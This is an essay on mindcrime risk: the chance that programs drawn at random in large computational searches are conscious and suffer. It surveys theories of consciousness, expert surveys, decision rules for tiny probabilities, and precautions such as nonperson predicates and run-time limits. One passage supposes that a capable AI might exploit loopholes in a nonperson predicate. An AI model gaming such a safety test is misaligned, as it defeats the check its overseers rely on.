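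*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) describes a robot to show how simple a conscious program might be. The robot has sensors for light, temperature and its own energy level, and gets a reward based on each. It compares each reward with its past average, then broadcasts to the rest of its program the reward that differs most from its average. The robot uses this signal to adjust its behaviour, records it in a log and can report the log when asked. A reward far above average would be conscious pleasure, and one far below would be conscious pain. This fits the outline of global workspace theory, yet most people would say that the robot feels nothing.

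Suppose a loose reading of the theory requires 100 bits of a program to be exactly right, and a strict reading requires 10,000. The shares of programs that qualify are then about 10<sup>−30</sup> and 10<sup>−3,010</sup>. A very large computation might run a program that meets the loose reading, but a computer made of the whole observable universe would almost certainly never run one that meets the strict reading. Both bit counts are invented, and the theories aren't precise enough to replace them with real ones.

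### The view that simple programs count a little

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, considers the robot marginally sentient. He thinks "conscious", like "table", is a label for a loose cluster of traits, and that a thing can fit the label more or less well. On this view, a process with only a few of the traits of a mind is a little conscious, just as people can see a face in toast even if the nose is missing.

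His best argument is that if consciousness switched on all at once during evolution, a completely unconscious mother and father must at some point have had a fully conscious child, although parents and children have very similar brains. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, takes the idea much further, arguing that every physical process is a computation with its own kind of consciousness. On his view, or that of the commenter who doubted that sentience is all or nothing, *f* could be close to 1, and the risk depends on how much each program counts.

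On his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests judging a process *P* by every concept *C* that might describe it:

value of *P* = Σ value(*C*) × plausibility(*P*, *C*).

He gives the example of killing an enemy in a video game. Seriously frustrating an agent's goals might have a value of −100, but the enemy is so simple that it barely counts as having goals.

Suppose that the concept fits a typical random program with a plausibility of one in ten million. Running one such program has a value of −0.00001, and running 10<sup>12</sup> of them has a value of −10 million, as bad as 100,000 serious frustrations. If instead only one program in 10<sup>15</sup> counts, but counts fully, the same sample has an expected value of −0.1. The first total is 100 million times larger, and it comes entirely from a plausibility that someone has to choose by moral judgement. Tomasik says that he feels little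 for present-day software, and he is undecided whether huge numbers of simple processes would deserve a lot of weight or a trivial amount.

The main objection is that the view applies to too many things. Tomasik's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies global workspace theory to stock exchanges, which broadcast prices to many trading systems that then adjust their actions. When a character named Alice asks why she shouldn't care only about humans and perhaps some animals, she is told that she can. Tomasik also notes that two electrons that repel each other seem to "prefer" being apart, and that particles vastly outnumber programs. If particles count, a computer contains countless tiny experiences even when it is switched off, and it isn't clear that running a program adds to them.

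### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on physical cause and effect within a system. The theory gives each system a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how far the system's present state constrains its past and future, beyond what its parts would do separately. To find it, one looks for the way of cutting the system apart that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, as when signals pass in only one direction, Φ is zero.

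In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and a program changes which transistors are on without changing how they are connected. Supporters of the theory conclude that such a machine has very little Φ whatever it runs, so even a perfect simulation of a brain on it would not be conscious. In the theory's favour, it explains why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness despite having most of the brain's neurons. The explanation is that the cerebellum consists of many nearly separate modules.

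Many people find the theory's consequences hard to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, would have more Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Tomasik mentions that under the theory even a metal ball would be slightly conscious, and that implications like this make the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene reluctant to accept the theory.

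On this theory, *f* is near zero for ordinary computers if a trace of experience in the hardware doesn't count. If the trace does count and is unpleasant, nearly every program is hazardous, including one that does nothing. Either way, the hazard depends on the chip, so there is little point in asking which programs are hazardous. If a search built random circuits and switched them on, *f* would be a share of circuits instead of programs.

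### Biological views

Some philosophers and scientists think that only living things can be conscious, which would make *f* zero in every language. The philosopher John Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a brain simulated on a computer to feel pain than to expect a simulated storm to make things wet. Every creature known to suffer is alive, and its feelings help it regulate a body that would otherwise die.

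Functionalists reply that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate, since a simulated calculator really adds. Searle's example doesn't settle whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey also pointed out that there is no evidence that consciousness requires biology.

Chandaria and colleagues separate views that require living material from those that require only the functions of an organism, such as maintaining itself. A program that simulated a whole organism might satisfy the second kind. Under these views, *f* would be positive but probably smaller than under other functionalist views, because the program would have to simulate a body as well as a mind.

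| View | Claim | Best argument | Main objection | *f* on ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism with a rich architecture | The right computations are enough | Replacing neurons one by one | Unclear how much architecture is needed | Tiny but positive |
| Tomasik's graded view | Simple programs count a little | No sharp boundary in evolution | Extends to stock exchanges and electrons | Up to nearly 1, with a tiny weight for each program |
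| Integrated information theory | The hardware's causes and effects decide | Explains the cerebellum | A grid of logic gates could surpass a brain | Near zero |
| Biological views | Only living things can suffer | A simulated storm makes nothing wet | A simulated calculator really adds | Zero |

### Whether a rock runs every program

Counting programs makes sense only if there is a fact about which program a machine is running. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

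A rock between 12:00 and 12:07 can be matched to a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it, so no two minutes share a state. If we label every state the rock is in during the odd-numbered minutes *a*, and every state during the even-numbered minutes *b*, the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any machine with a finite number of states and no input.

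If running the right program is enough for suffering, every rock would then suffer in every way that such a machine can. *N* and *f* would be useless for judging the risk, because the computer's metal case would already be running every program in the sample and cancelling the search would prevent no suffering.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's rock matches only the record of one run. To run the program, the rock would have to change to *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there, but in slightly different weather it might have done something else. It would also need the right response for any states of the machine that didn't come up in those seven minutes.

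These two conditions are easy to meet. Chalmers showed that an object meets them for every machine without input if it has a clock, which is any part that reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. Adding inputs makes the conditions harder to meet, but an object that has a dial and records all its inputs still counts as running every machine with the same outward behaviour. For example, such an object that always prints 0 would count as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then prints 0 whatever the result.

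Chalmers's solution is to describe a program by its parts, such as the cells of a Turing machine's tape. To run the program, an object must have a separate physical region for each part and respond correctly to every combination of the parts' states. An arbitrary way of matching physical states to program states almost never passes this test. Someone could rig an object to pass by making every part store the state of all the others, but with three parts it would triple in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as large. Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic object runs a complex program unless it has the right causal structure, so a rock doesn't run the programs in the sample.

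One machine can run several programs at once. If a sampled program emulates another, both run, and Chalmers would expect two minds if both programs were of the right kind. The number of suffering minds can therefore exceed *N* × *f*, which counts only the hazardous programs drawn.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to relying on what would have happened in other circumstances. Bishop argues that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same steps as a program's run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Suppose a robot is conscious while it responds to a known input. Deleting the parts of its program that never run on this input changes nothing that happens, yet on Chalmers's account it could change what the robot feels.

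This matters for random programs because they usually run without input, so each follows a single path. If the steps alone are enough for suffering, a program that plays back a recording of a suffering mind is hazardous. If coin tosses pick the program's bits, this would hardly change *f*, because a recording of a long run usually takes far more bits than the program that produced it. But if the steps alone were enough, rocks would again count as suffering.

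Tomasik, elsewhere on Reducing Suffering, shares Bishop's concern and would allow every interpretation of an object but give most of them almost no weight. If it takes *K* bits to describe how physical states correspond to program states, the interpretation might get a weight proportional to 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. In a computer, a given voltage generally stands for the same digit everywhere, which takes few bits to describe. Finding a mind in a rock would require listing what each physical state stands for, which takes far more bits. But very simple computations, which are easy to find in any object, also get high weights, and Tomasik allows that they might dominate the moral total.

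Mallah instead proposes a stricter test of whether a system's parts are independent, based on the information they carry. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists three choices behind any claim that an object runs an algorithm: where the object ends and its surroundings begin, which inputs and outputs to consider, and what its states mean. Engineers make all three choices when they design a computer, which is enough for counting runs. This is less satisfactory if suffering depends on those choices, because pain shouldn't depend on an engineer's conventions.

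### What experts think about AI systems

Recent surveys and models show how much opinions differ. They are about AI systems that people build, not programs drawn at random, so none of their percentages is an estimate of *f*.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The median researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, 25 per cent that one would by 2034 and 70 per cent that one would by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12 per cent, so some must have given answers much higher than the median. The median chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience was 10 per cent among researchers and 25 per cent among the public.

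Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. The median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computer systems can in principle have subjective experience, and a 73 per cent chance that someone will create one that does. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably has too many people who take the idea seriously.

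The 90 per cent figure is the most relevant to *f*, since *f* is zero if no computer system can have experiences. But a positive *f* could still be one in a thousand or 10<sup>−1000</sup>. Some participants may also have been thinking of special hardware rather than ordinary computers. The survey covered only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which leaves out the simple programs Tomasik discusses.

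Shiller and colleagues built a model that combines 13 views of consciousness, including global workspace theory and views based on similarity to living brains. The model uses judgements of how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as internal representations of itself. Sixteen experts supplied these judgements for language models and two for chickens, while the researchers supplied their own for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The model starts with a one in six probability that each system is conscious, then adjusts it based on these judgements.

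| System | Median probability of consciousness | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 |

A likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence for consciousness, and one below 1 is evidence against it. For language models, the median probability ranged from 0.02 on the view that emphasizes biology to 0.57 on one that emphasizes cognitive complexity. Shiller and colleagues chose the starting probability mainly to make differences between systems easy to see, so they don't conclude that language models have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious. They are more confident in the ranking of the systems, which stayed the same for every starting probability they tried.

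The starting probability of consciousness would matter even more for a random program. If it were one in a billion, evidence as strong as the model's evidence for human consciousness would raise it to only about 28 in a billion. Choosing the starting probability means guessing how common conscious programs are, which is most of what we want to find out in estimating *f*.

Chandaria and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, used their five levels of description to calculate the probability that current language models are conscious. The results ran from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which level they treated as decisive and how they read the evidence. They warn that the spread shows how much the answer depends on assumptions and isn't a measured range. People can at least talk to these models and study their design, but nobody has examined most of the programs in a random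 sample.

### Conscious programs that don't suffer

Even the correct theory of consciousness wouldn't be enough to find *f*, because a conscious program need not suffer. *f* is the share of programs that are conscious, multiplied by the share of conscious programs that suffer. If half of conscious programs suffer, the second share only halves *f*, a trivial change compared with the differences between theories. But if pain required machinery that most conscious programs lack, and that machinery took another 50 bits, *f* would be about 10<sup>15</sup> times smaller.

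In simple programs it may be unclear whether an experience is good or bad. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, might get +5 for finding food and +1 for failing. Subtracting 6 from both rewards gives −1 and −5, but in a task of fixed length the agent still learns to look for food in the same way. Tomasik notes that we therefore can't tell pleasure from pain by the sign of a reward. He compares the agent to a waist-high boulder on a beach, which is slightly like a table and slightly like a chair.

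Tomasik finds the same ambiguity in a program that searches for the shortest route through a network. The program might be happy because it nearly always reaches its goal, or unhappy because it spends almost its whole run without having reached it. He imagines giving the program a model of itself and clever ways to avoid being shut off, and still can't tell which description fits better.

Counting satisfied and frustrated goals doesn't help either. If 20 programs write to the same part of a disk in turn, 19 of them have their work overwritten. We could count those 19 as frustrated, or count all 20 as satisfied if their goal was only to put some pattern on the disk.

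### Whether pain and pleasure are symmetrical

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argued that pain and pleasure should be equally easy to produce in computers designed for the purpose. He imagined one kind of hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy (*H* units), and another that produces as much pain as possible per joule (*D* units). By symmetry, his default expectation was that *H* = *D*. If a feeling needs connections to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, both pain and pleasure need them equally.

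Human experience may suggest otherwise, since the pain of a deadly injury can be more intense than the pleasure of sex. Shulman attributed this to evolution, because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once. Designed hardware needn't have the same imbalance.

Random programs aren't designed to produce happiness or suffering, but a related symmetry might apply to them. Suppose that adding a routine of *c* bits could turn any suffering program into an equally happy one, and that another routine of *c* bits could do the reverse. Coin tosses would then produce neither kind more than 2<sup>*c*</sup> times as often as the other, which is about a thousand times if *c* is 10. Nobody knows whether such routines exist, and longer ones would allow a much greater imbalance.

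Knutsson (2017) replied that Shulman's claim is too unclear to assess. Nobody can say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and Knutsson sees the same problem with pleasure and pain. One proposal is to use the smallest difference a subject can notice as the unit. That might work for moderate pain in people, but it is much less clear that it would work for fish. Hardware built to maximize noticeable differences might also produce a great many of them without suffering especially severely.

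Knutsson adds that *H* and *D* measure totals, not intensity. Even if the totals are equal, the worst possible pain might be far more intense than the greatest possible pleasure. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the costs of developing hardware, which might be lower for pain than for pleasure.

The lack of a unit also undermines *N* × *f* × *s*, because we can't put a number on *s*, the average suffering in a hazardous program, without saying how many mild pains equal a severe one.

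### Minds that arise by accident

A commenter whom Shulman addressed as Gwern also doubted the symmetry, arguing that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves can easily cause horrific pain but it is hard to induce pleasure. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to malfunction, and that artificial minds needn't have the same link. His answer seems right for the first generation of a search, because randomly sampled programs did not evolve. Later generations might develop the link if the search favoured programs that learned to avoid failure.

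The exchange also produced an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Most arrangements of the outside world would not satisfy a mind that has goals for that world and accurate information about it. In a random program, nothing would match a mind's goals to its surroundings, so an accidental mind with definite goals would probably be frustrated. The argument doesn't apply to minds without such goals, which may be far more common because they are simpler.

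Another view is that accidental minds would mostly be too brief and chaotic to suffer much. Physicists expect something similar of brains that might form by random fluctuations of matter, because the simplest arrangement that counts as a mind is by far the most likely and falls apart almost at once. The random memory contents in Deutsch's example might be like this if they had to contain a mind already in the middle of an experience. In that case *s* would be very small unless the brief experience happened to be intense, and that experience could as easily be bewilderment as pain.

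This view is less convincing for programs drawn by coin tosses. Coin tosses favour short programs, and a short program that contained a mind would probably have to generate it from simple rules. Such a mind might have orderly surroundings and last until the run-time limit. Most five-state Turing machines that never halt get stuck in a loop, and a mind produced this way might too, repeating one bad second millions of times.

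### Different totals for the same sample

Two people can agree on every fact about a sample of programs and still disagree about whether running it was bad. Suppose that a computation runs 10<sup>12</sup> programs, of which 1,000 have experiences. Of these, 600 contain 2 units of pleasure each, 390 contain 1 unit of pain each, and 10 contain 50 units of pain each. The hazardous fraction is 400 in 10<sup>12</sup>, or one in 2.5 billion. In total, the sample contains 1,200 units of pleasure and 890 of pain.

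| How much pain counts | Total |
|---|---|
| As much as pleasure | 1,200 − 890 = +310 |
| Twice as much as pleasure | 1,200 − 1,780 = −580 |
| Only pain counts | −890 |

The first row is the classical utilitarian total. The second follows what Knutsson calls weak negative utilitarianism, which counts both pleasure and pain but gives pain more weight. The factor of two is only an example. Some suffering-focused views also hold that no amount of pleasure can make up for extreme suffering. On those views, the ten worst programs would be enough to make the whole computation bad. All these totals assume that pleasure and pain come in comparable units, which Knutsson questions.

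Running ten times as many programs would multiply every expected total by ten. A classical utilitarian would have a reason to run the larger computation, while the others would have a stronger reason to stop it. They all use the same *f*, but a classical utilitarian also needs to know how much pleasure the sample contains.

The difference remains even if pleasure and pain are balanced. Suppose every conscious program has one unit of either, with equal probability. The expected classical total is then zero however many programs run. For someone who counts pain double, each conscious program has an expected value of −0.5, so the expected total falls as more programs run. Tomasik concludes that people who give more weight to suffering have a reason to want fewer simple programs to run when it is unclear whether those programs feel more good or bad.

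## Acting while the fraction is unknown

Nobody yet knows which theory of consciousness is right, but someone planning a large search has to decide whether to run it. They can hold several guesses about *f*, with some confidence in each.

Suppose an operator is 99 per cent confident that *f* is 2<sup>−500</sup> and gives the remaining 1 per cent to 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion, in case quite simple programs can suffer. A search of 10<sup>18</sup> programs will almost certainly include no hazardous ones if *f* is 2<sup>−500</sup>, but about 909,000 if *f* is 2<sup>−40</sup>. The expected number is 1 per cent of 909,000, or about 9,000, even though the search will most likely include none.

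Someone who knew that *f* was one in 110 trillion would also expect about 9,000 hazardous programs among 10<sup>18</sup>, but they would be practically certain to run at least 8,000. If *f* is uncertain, the chance of any harm is only 1 per cent. The difference is much smaller in a search of 10<sup>12</sup> programs, where the chance is 0.9 per cent if *f* is known and 0.6 per cent if it is uncertain.

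The two situations also differ when people repeat the search. If the frequency is known, every new search adds about 9,000 hazardous programs. If it is uncertain, all searches that use the same language, sampling rule and time limit still share the same *f*, so a hundred of them will either all be harmless or all be harmful.

Nearly all of the expected harm comes from the 1 per cent chance that *f* has the higher value. Cutting that chance to 0.1 per cent would reduce the expected number to about 900, while replacing 2<sup>−500</sup> with zero would not noticeably change it. An argument that *f* is probably negligible therefore does little to reduce the expected harm unless it also makes the higher value less likely.

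### Whether a small chance should count

Many people treat a 1 per cent chance as zero. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson reasonably calls this foolish.

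The decision is harder when the probability really is tiny. Suppose the operator thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the fraction is 2<sup>−40</sup>, but plans to run 10<sup>28</sup> programs. The expected number of hazardous programs is again about 9,000. Should the operator give up a search that would certainly spare a thousand animals from painful experiments, to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing far more pain?

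Under expected value theory, one should give it up if each hazardous program is as bad as one animal's pain. Wilkinson calls the corresponding view about benefits *fanaticism*. On this view, for any modest good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the modest good for certain. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but argues that denying it is worse.

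*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to deny that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can be better than a modest payoff that is certain. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket is worth 10<sup>50,000</sup> years and has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

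A *reckless* theory implies that we should take the last ticket, much as fanaticism does. A *timid* theory implies that we should refuse some swap because no gain, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. The only other option is to accept that a series of improvements can end in something no better than its starting point.

Beckstead and Thomas note that the paradox also works with suffering. A search with a 99.9 per cent chance of running ten hazardous programs seems worse than one that is certain to run a single hazardous program, and a search with a slightly lower chance of running a hundred seems worse still. About 4,600 such steps bring the chance down to 1 per cent, and about 27,600 bring it down to one in a trillion. Anyone who prefers the last search to the first, however much suffering the last might cause, must hold that at some step a search risking ten times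 the suffering is no worse than the one before it, because the chance of that suffering is 0.1 per cent lower.

As Beckstead and Thomas point out, an extreme *liking* for risk where bad outcomes are concerned could justify ignoring a small chance of enormous suffering. An ordinary dislike of risk does not justify it, because someone who dislikes risk would rather have 9,000 hazardous programs for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 909,000.

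#### Capping the badness

Another way to avoid recklessness is to put a limit on how bad suffering can be in total. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become any less bad. A limit also makes the decision depend on events that the operator can't affect. If distant galaxies already contain enough suffering to bring the total close to the limit, running a few more hazardous programs on Earth makes the total almost no worse. The operator would therefore need to know how much suffering those galaxies contain before deciding whether to run the search. Wilkinson makes a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt.

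#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. People often justify expected value theory by its long-run results, since the average result of enough independent gambles approaches the expected value. According to Wilkinson, Monton replies that we live only once and not for long, so nobody faces enough gambles to count on a very unlikely success. Wilkinson grants that this may be reasonable for choices about one's own life, but argues that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people. If all those people followed expected value theory, even very unlikely successes would eventually happen.

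This reply is weaker for *f* than for most risks, because searches of the same kind aren't independent gambles. If a trillion operators all faced the same one-in-a-trillion chance that *f* is high, almost certainly none of their searches would be harmful, but if one was, they all would be. Following expected value could still give good results over many unrelated moral gambles, of which this would be one.

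Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argues that people can't assign precise probabilities, so any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error. He concludes that if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those just above zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin too. If we may ignore probabilities below some small number *ε*, we may also ignore those below 2*ε*, then 3*ε*, and so on up to 1. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the decision, which needn't rule out fanaticism. He is still right that people's probabilities are imprecise. Nobody can tell whether their confidence that *f* is 2<sup>−40</sup> should be one in a trillion or one in 10<sup>15</sup>, yet the expected number of hazardous programs would be 9,000 in the first case and 9 in the second.

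A threshold also gives different results depending on how finely the outcomes are divided. In the first example, the chance that some program suffers is 1 per cent, but the chance of any exact number of hazardous programs, such as 909,495, is at most about four in a million. Someone who ignored every outcome less likely than one in 100,000 could therefore ignore the whole risk by treating each number as a separate outcome. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at each end, up to the threshold, except to break ties.

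Even the repaired rule doesn't specify what counts as one decision. The operator could split the 10<sup>18</sup> programs into a trillion searches of a million programs each. Each search would have about nine chances in a billion of including a hazardous program, below a threshold of one in a million, but the searches together would still have a 1 per cent chance of causing harm.

Here is how the views apply to the two examples, counting harm in hazardous programs.

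| How to value the risk | 1% chance of 909,000 | One-in-a-trillion chance of 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | About 9,000 | About 9,000 |
| Set aside the worst outcomes, up to one in a million | About 9,000 | None, except to break ties |
| Cap the total badness at a million hazardous programs | About 9,000 | 0.000001 |

The operator in the first example can take the risk seriously without being a fanatic. They could dismiss it if they ignored probabilities below 2 per cent, but few people would accept that threshold for a fire or a plane crash.

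The second example is much less clear. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be satisfied, but also considers preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Such a middle position seems sensible here, because someone who takes one-in-a-trillion chances seriously should also consider the chance that the search will find a way to prevent immense suffering. Without evidence about either chance, the decision depends on which made-up number is larger.

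### Nonperson predicates

An operator could also reduce the risk by testing programs before running them, for example with a nonperson predicate, which may reject any number of harmless programs but must never clear a program that is a person. Yudkowsky suggested using several of these tests. A quick one would clear most programs, slower ones would be used on the rest, and a program could run if any test cleared it. This saves time, but a single faulty test could let a person through.

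In *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky (2015) admits to having only trivial tests of this kind, such as one that clears rocks and nothing else. He explains that a useful test must clear enough programs to build a capable AI. Such an AI would need accurate models of people, and this need might lead it to exploit any loophole in the test.

Screening is easier when programs are drawn at random, because they weren't selected to exploit loopholes in the test. The operator also may not need any program that models people, so the test can reject anything complicated. But a nonperson predicate, which checks only that a program isn't a person, could approve a program that suffers as a mouse does, so the operator needs a test for suffering instead.

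Refusing most programs doesn't by itself make a search safer. Suppose a test clears one harmless program in a thousand but one hazardous program in a hundred. The hazardous share is then ten times higher among cleared programs than among unscreened ones. An operator who keeps drawing programs until 10<sup>18</sup> have passed the test would expect about 90,000 hazardous ones, compared with 9,000 among the same number of unscreened programs. A test could have this effect if it discarded dull programs and kept those with complex behaviour.

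#### The objection from Rice's theorem

One commenter on *Computation Hazards* argued that a test for suffering in arbitrary programs is impossible, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding what programs compute. Another replied that simulated humans aren't arbitrary programs. The first answered that deciding which programs simulate humans is also impossible.

But Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a nonperson predicate that rejects every program it can't classify. The first commenter accepted that a test might reject every program that suffers, but asked whether it would also reject so many other programs that it would cripple the system using it. Older versions of LessWrong's entry on nonperson predicates also said that a perfect test is impossible, and recommended treating unclear cases as possible persons. The theorem may not apply to every trait that matters. Fox (2024)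 found that the theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary AI system has a given trait, contrary to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

#### Tests that run the program

A test that works by running the program may cause the suffering it is meant to prevent. Altair warned that a test might simulate a person by running parts of a program, or by modelling a person for comparison. Butnaru wrote in a LessWrong comment that a nonperson predicate must not commit mindcrime. Asking an advanced AI for a better test could have the same result. According to LessWrong, an AI that tried to predict what people would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought would be unusually likely to create conscious models of them.

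Running a pilot sample of programs could still be worthwhile, because the results would be evidence about the rest, but it would require a way to recognize suffering in the record of a run, which nobody has. Suppose the operator in the first example had one and used it to check a pilot of 10<sup>13</sup> programs. If *f* is 2<sup>−40</sup>, about nine of them would be hazardous, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 9,000. Finding none would therefore reduce the operator's probability that *f* is 2<sup>−40</sup> from 1 per cent to about one in 900,000, and the expected number of hazardous programs in the full search from 9,000 to about one. Before the pilot is run, the expected number of hazardous programs in it is 0.09.

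### Limits on length and run time

Altair's simplest suggestion was to limit the size of computations. Unlike a nonperson predicate, a limit doesn't require anyone to examine each program.

A limit on program length excludes every hazardous program if it is below the length of the shortest one. If coin tosses choose self-delimiting programs and *f* is 2<sup>−40</sup>, no hazardous program can be shorter than 40 bits, because a shorter one would by itself make *f* larger than 2<sup>−40</sup>. A limit of 39 bits would therefore make the search safe under both of the operator's guesses. The limit has to count any data that a program reads, since a short program could otherwise load a mind from a file.

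But there are at most about 550 billion such programs, so the operator's 10<sup>18</sup> draws are enough to run each of them nearly two million times. The operator would not find anything useful that takes 40 bits or more.

A run-time limit excludes large minds more effectively than small ones. At 1,000 operations per neuron per simulated second, as in the simplest model that Shulman and Bostrom considered in 2012, a limit of 10<sup>12</sup> operations would stop a simulation of a human brain after about a hundredth of a second of simulated time. The same limit would let a simulation of a worm's 302 neurons run for 38 simulated days, so it would do little to protect worms if they can suffer.

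The limit on how long a program runs should be set in steps rather than seconds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. At a million times human speed, a program stopped after one second could already have suffered for more than eleven days of subjective time.

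Strict limits also make a search less useful. Altair expected that limiting the size of programs would also keep them below general intelligence, and considered such limits a good step in the meantime. The limits would hardly hinder a search for short formulas, but could defeat the purpose of a search for programs that learn from long experience.

### Languages that can't express minds

Restricting the programming language lets an operator rule out certain programs without testing each one. If a language has no way to repeat an instruction, a program of 1,000 instructions finishes within 1,000 steps. Such a language can express many formulas, but not a program that sorts lists of arbitrary length.

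Choosing a language in which every program halts isn't enough to prevent a mind from running. Such a language might still allow an instruction like "repeat this a trillion times", which a program could use to run an emulator for a trillion steps. The emulator could then run any mind that fits within those steps.

Limiting memory is a stricter precaution. A program with 20 bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, has only about a million possible states. If it receives no input, it must halt or start repeating itself within about a million steps. Theories on which suffering requires an elaborate architecture would probably count all such programs as harmless. On Tomasik's graded view, some of them might still suffer a little, so a restricted language can't guarantee safety on every theory.

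LessWrong lists a similar idea for AI systems that deal with people, called the "mindblind genie". This limited AI wouldn't model other minds, except perhaps with a narrow class of models that its makers are confident aren't sentient. It would avoid much of the risk from targeted computations but would be bad at predicting what people want or how they will react.

### Ignoring blind sampling or taking precautions

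One response is that blind sampling is too weak to worry about. The commenter on *Computation Hazards* who dismissed brute force doubted that anything except intentional, directed simulations was of much interest.

A comparison of computing time supports this. If each of the operator's 10<sup>18</sup> programs runs for a million steps, the 9,000 expected hazardous programs run for about 9 billion steps in total, enough to run the simplest model of a human brain for about a ten-thousandth of a second. Deliberately simulating a suffering person for one second would therefore take about 10,000 times as many steps.

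Deliberately made minds are also easy to multiply. Shulman and Bostrom expect that once someone can build a few digital minds affordably, their number could grow exponentially until something else limits it. Finding one mind by random search doesn't make finding a second any more likely, though someone could save the first and copy it.

But the number of steps a program runs doesn't measure how much it suffers. If a simple program can suffer intensely in far fewer steps than a human brain uses, the comparison understates the harm from blind sampling. Even if deliberate modelling is the larger problem, that doesn't justify refusing an easy precaution against the smaller one.

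Under every view in the table, a precaution with no drawbacks is worth taking, because even someone who otherwise ignores tiny probabilities uses them to break ties. Most operators need a run-time limit anyway, and they can often restrict memory to what the task requires. The disagreement about tiny probabilities matters only for precautions that make a search more expensive or less useful. One option LessWrong lists for mindcrime is to ignore it until civilization spreads between the stars, because the harm before then is small compared with what is at stake afterwards. That reasoning might justify rejecting a precaution that seriously reduced the chance of a good future, but not one with almost no drawbacks.

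It would be more reasonable to ignore the risk from blind sampling if ordinary computers couldn't be conscious, or if a program could cause suffering only when thousands of its bits were exactly right. Strong evidence that *f* is below 2<sup>−100</sup> would also be enough to ignore the risk from this search, since 10<sup>18</sup> programs would then include fewer than 10<sup>−12</sup> hazardous ones on average.

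Discovering a single short, fast program that suffers would be a reason to take precautions. If the program were 50 bits long, coin tosses would produce it about 890 times in 10<sup>18</sup> draws, and the operator could no longer hope that the search contained no suffering. The fraction *f* would also be higher if many unrelated designs turned out to be able to suffer, or if the operator chose a sampling distribution that happened to favour them.

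The case for precautions also grows with the size of the search. Under the operator's original guesses, the expected number of hazardous programs in a search of a billion is 0.00001, which would hardly justify any expense. It reaches one in a search of about 110 trillion.
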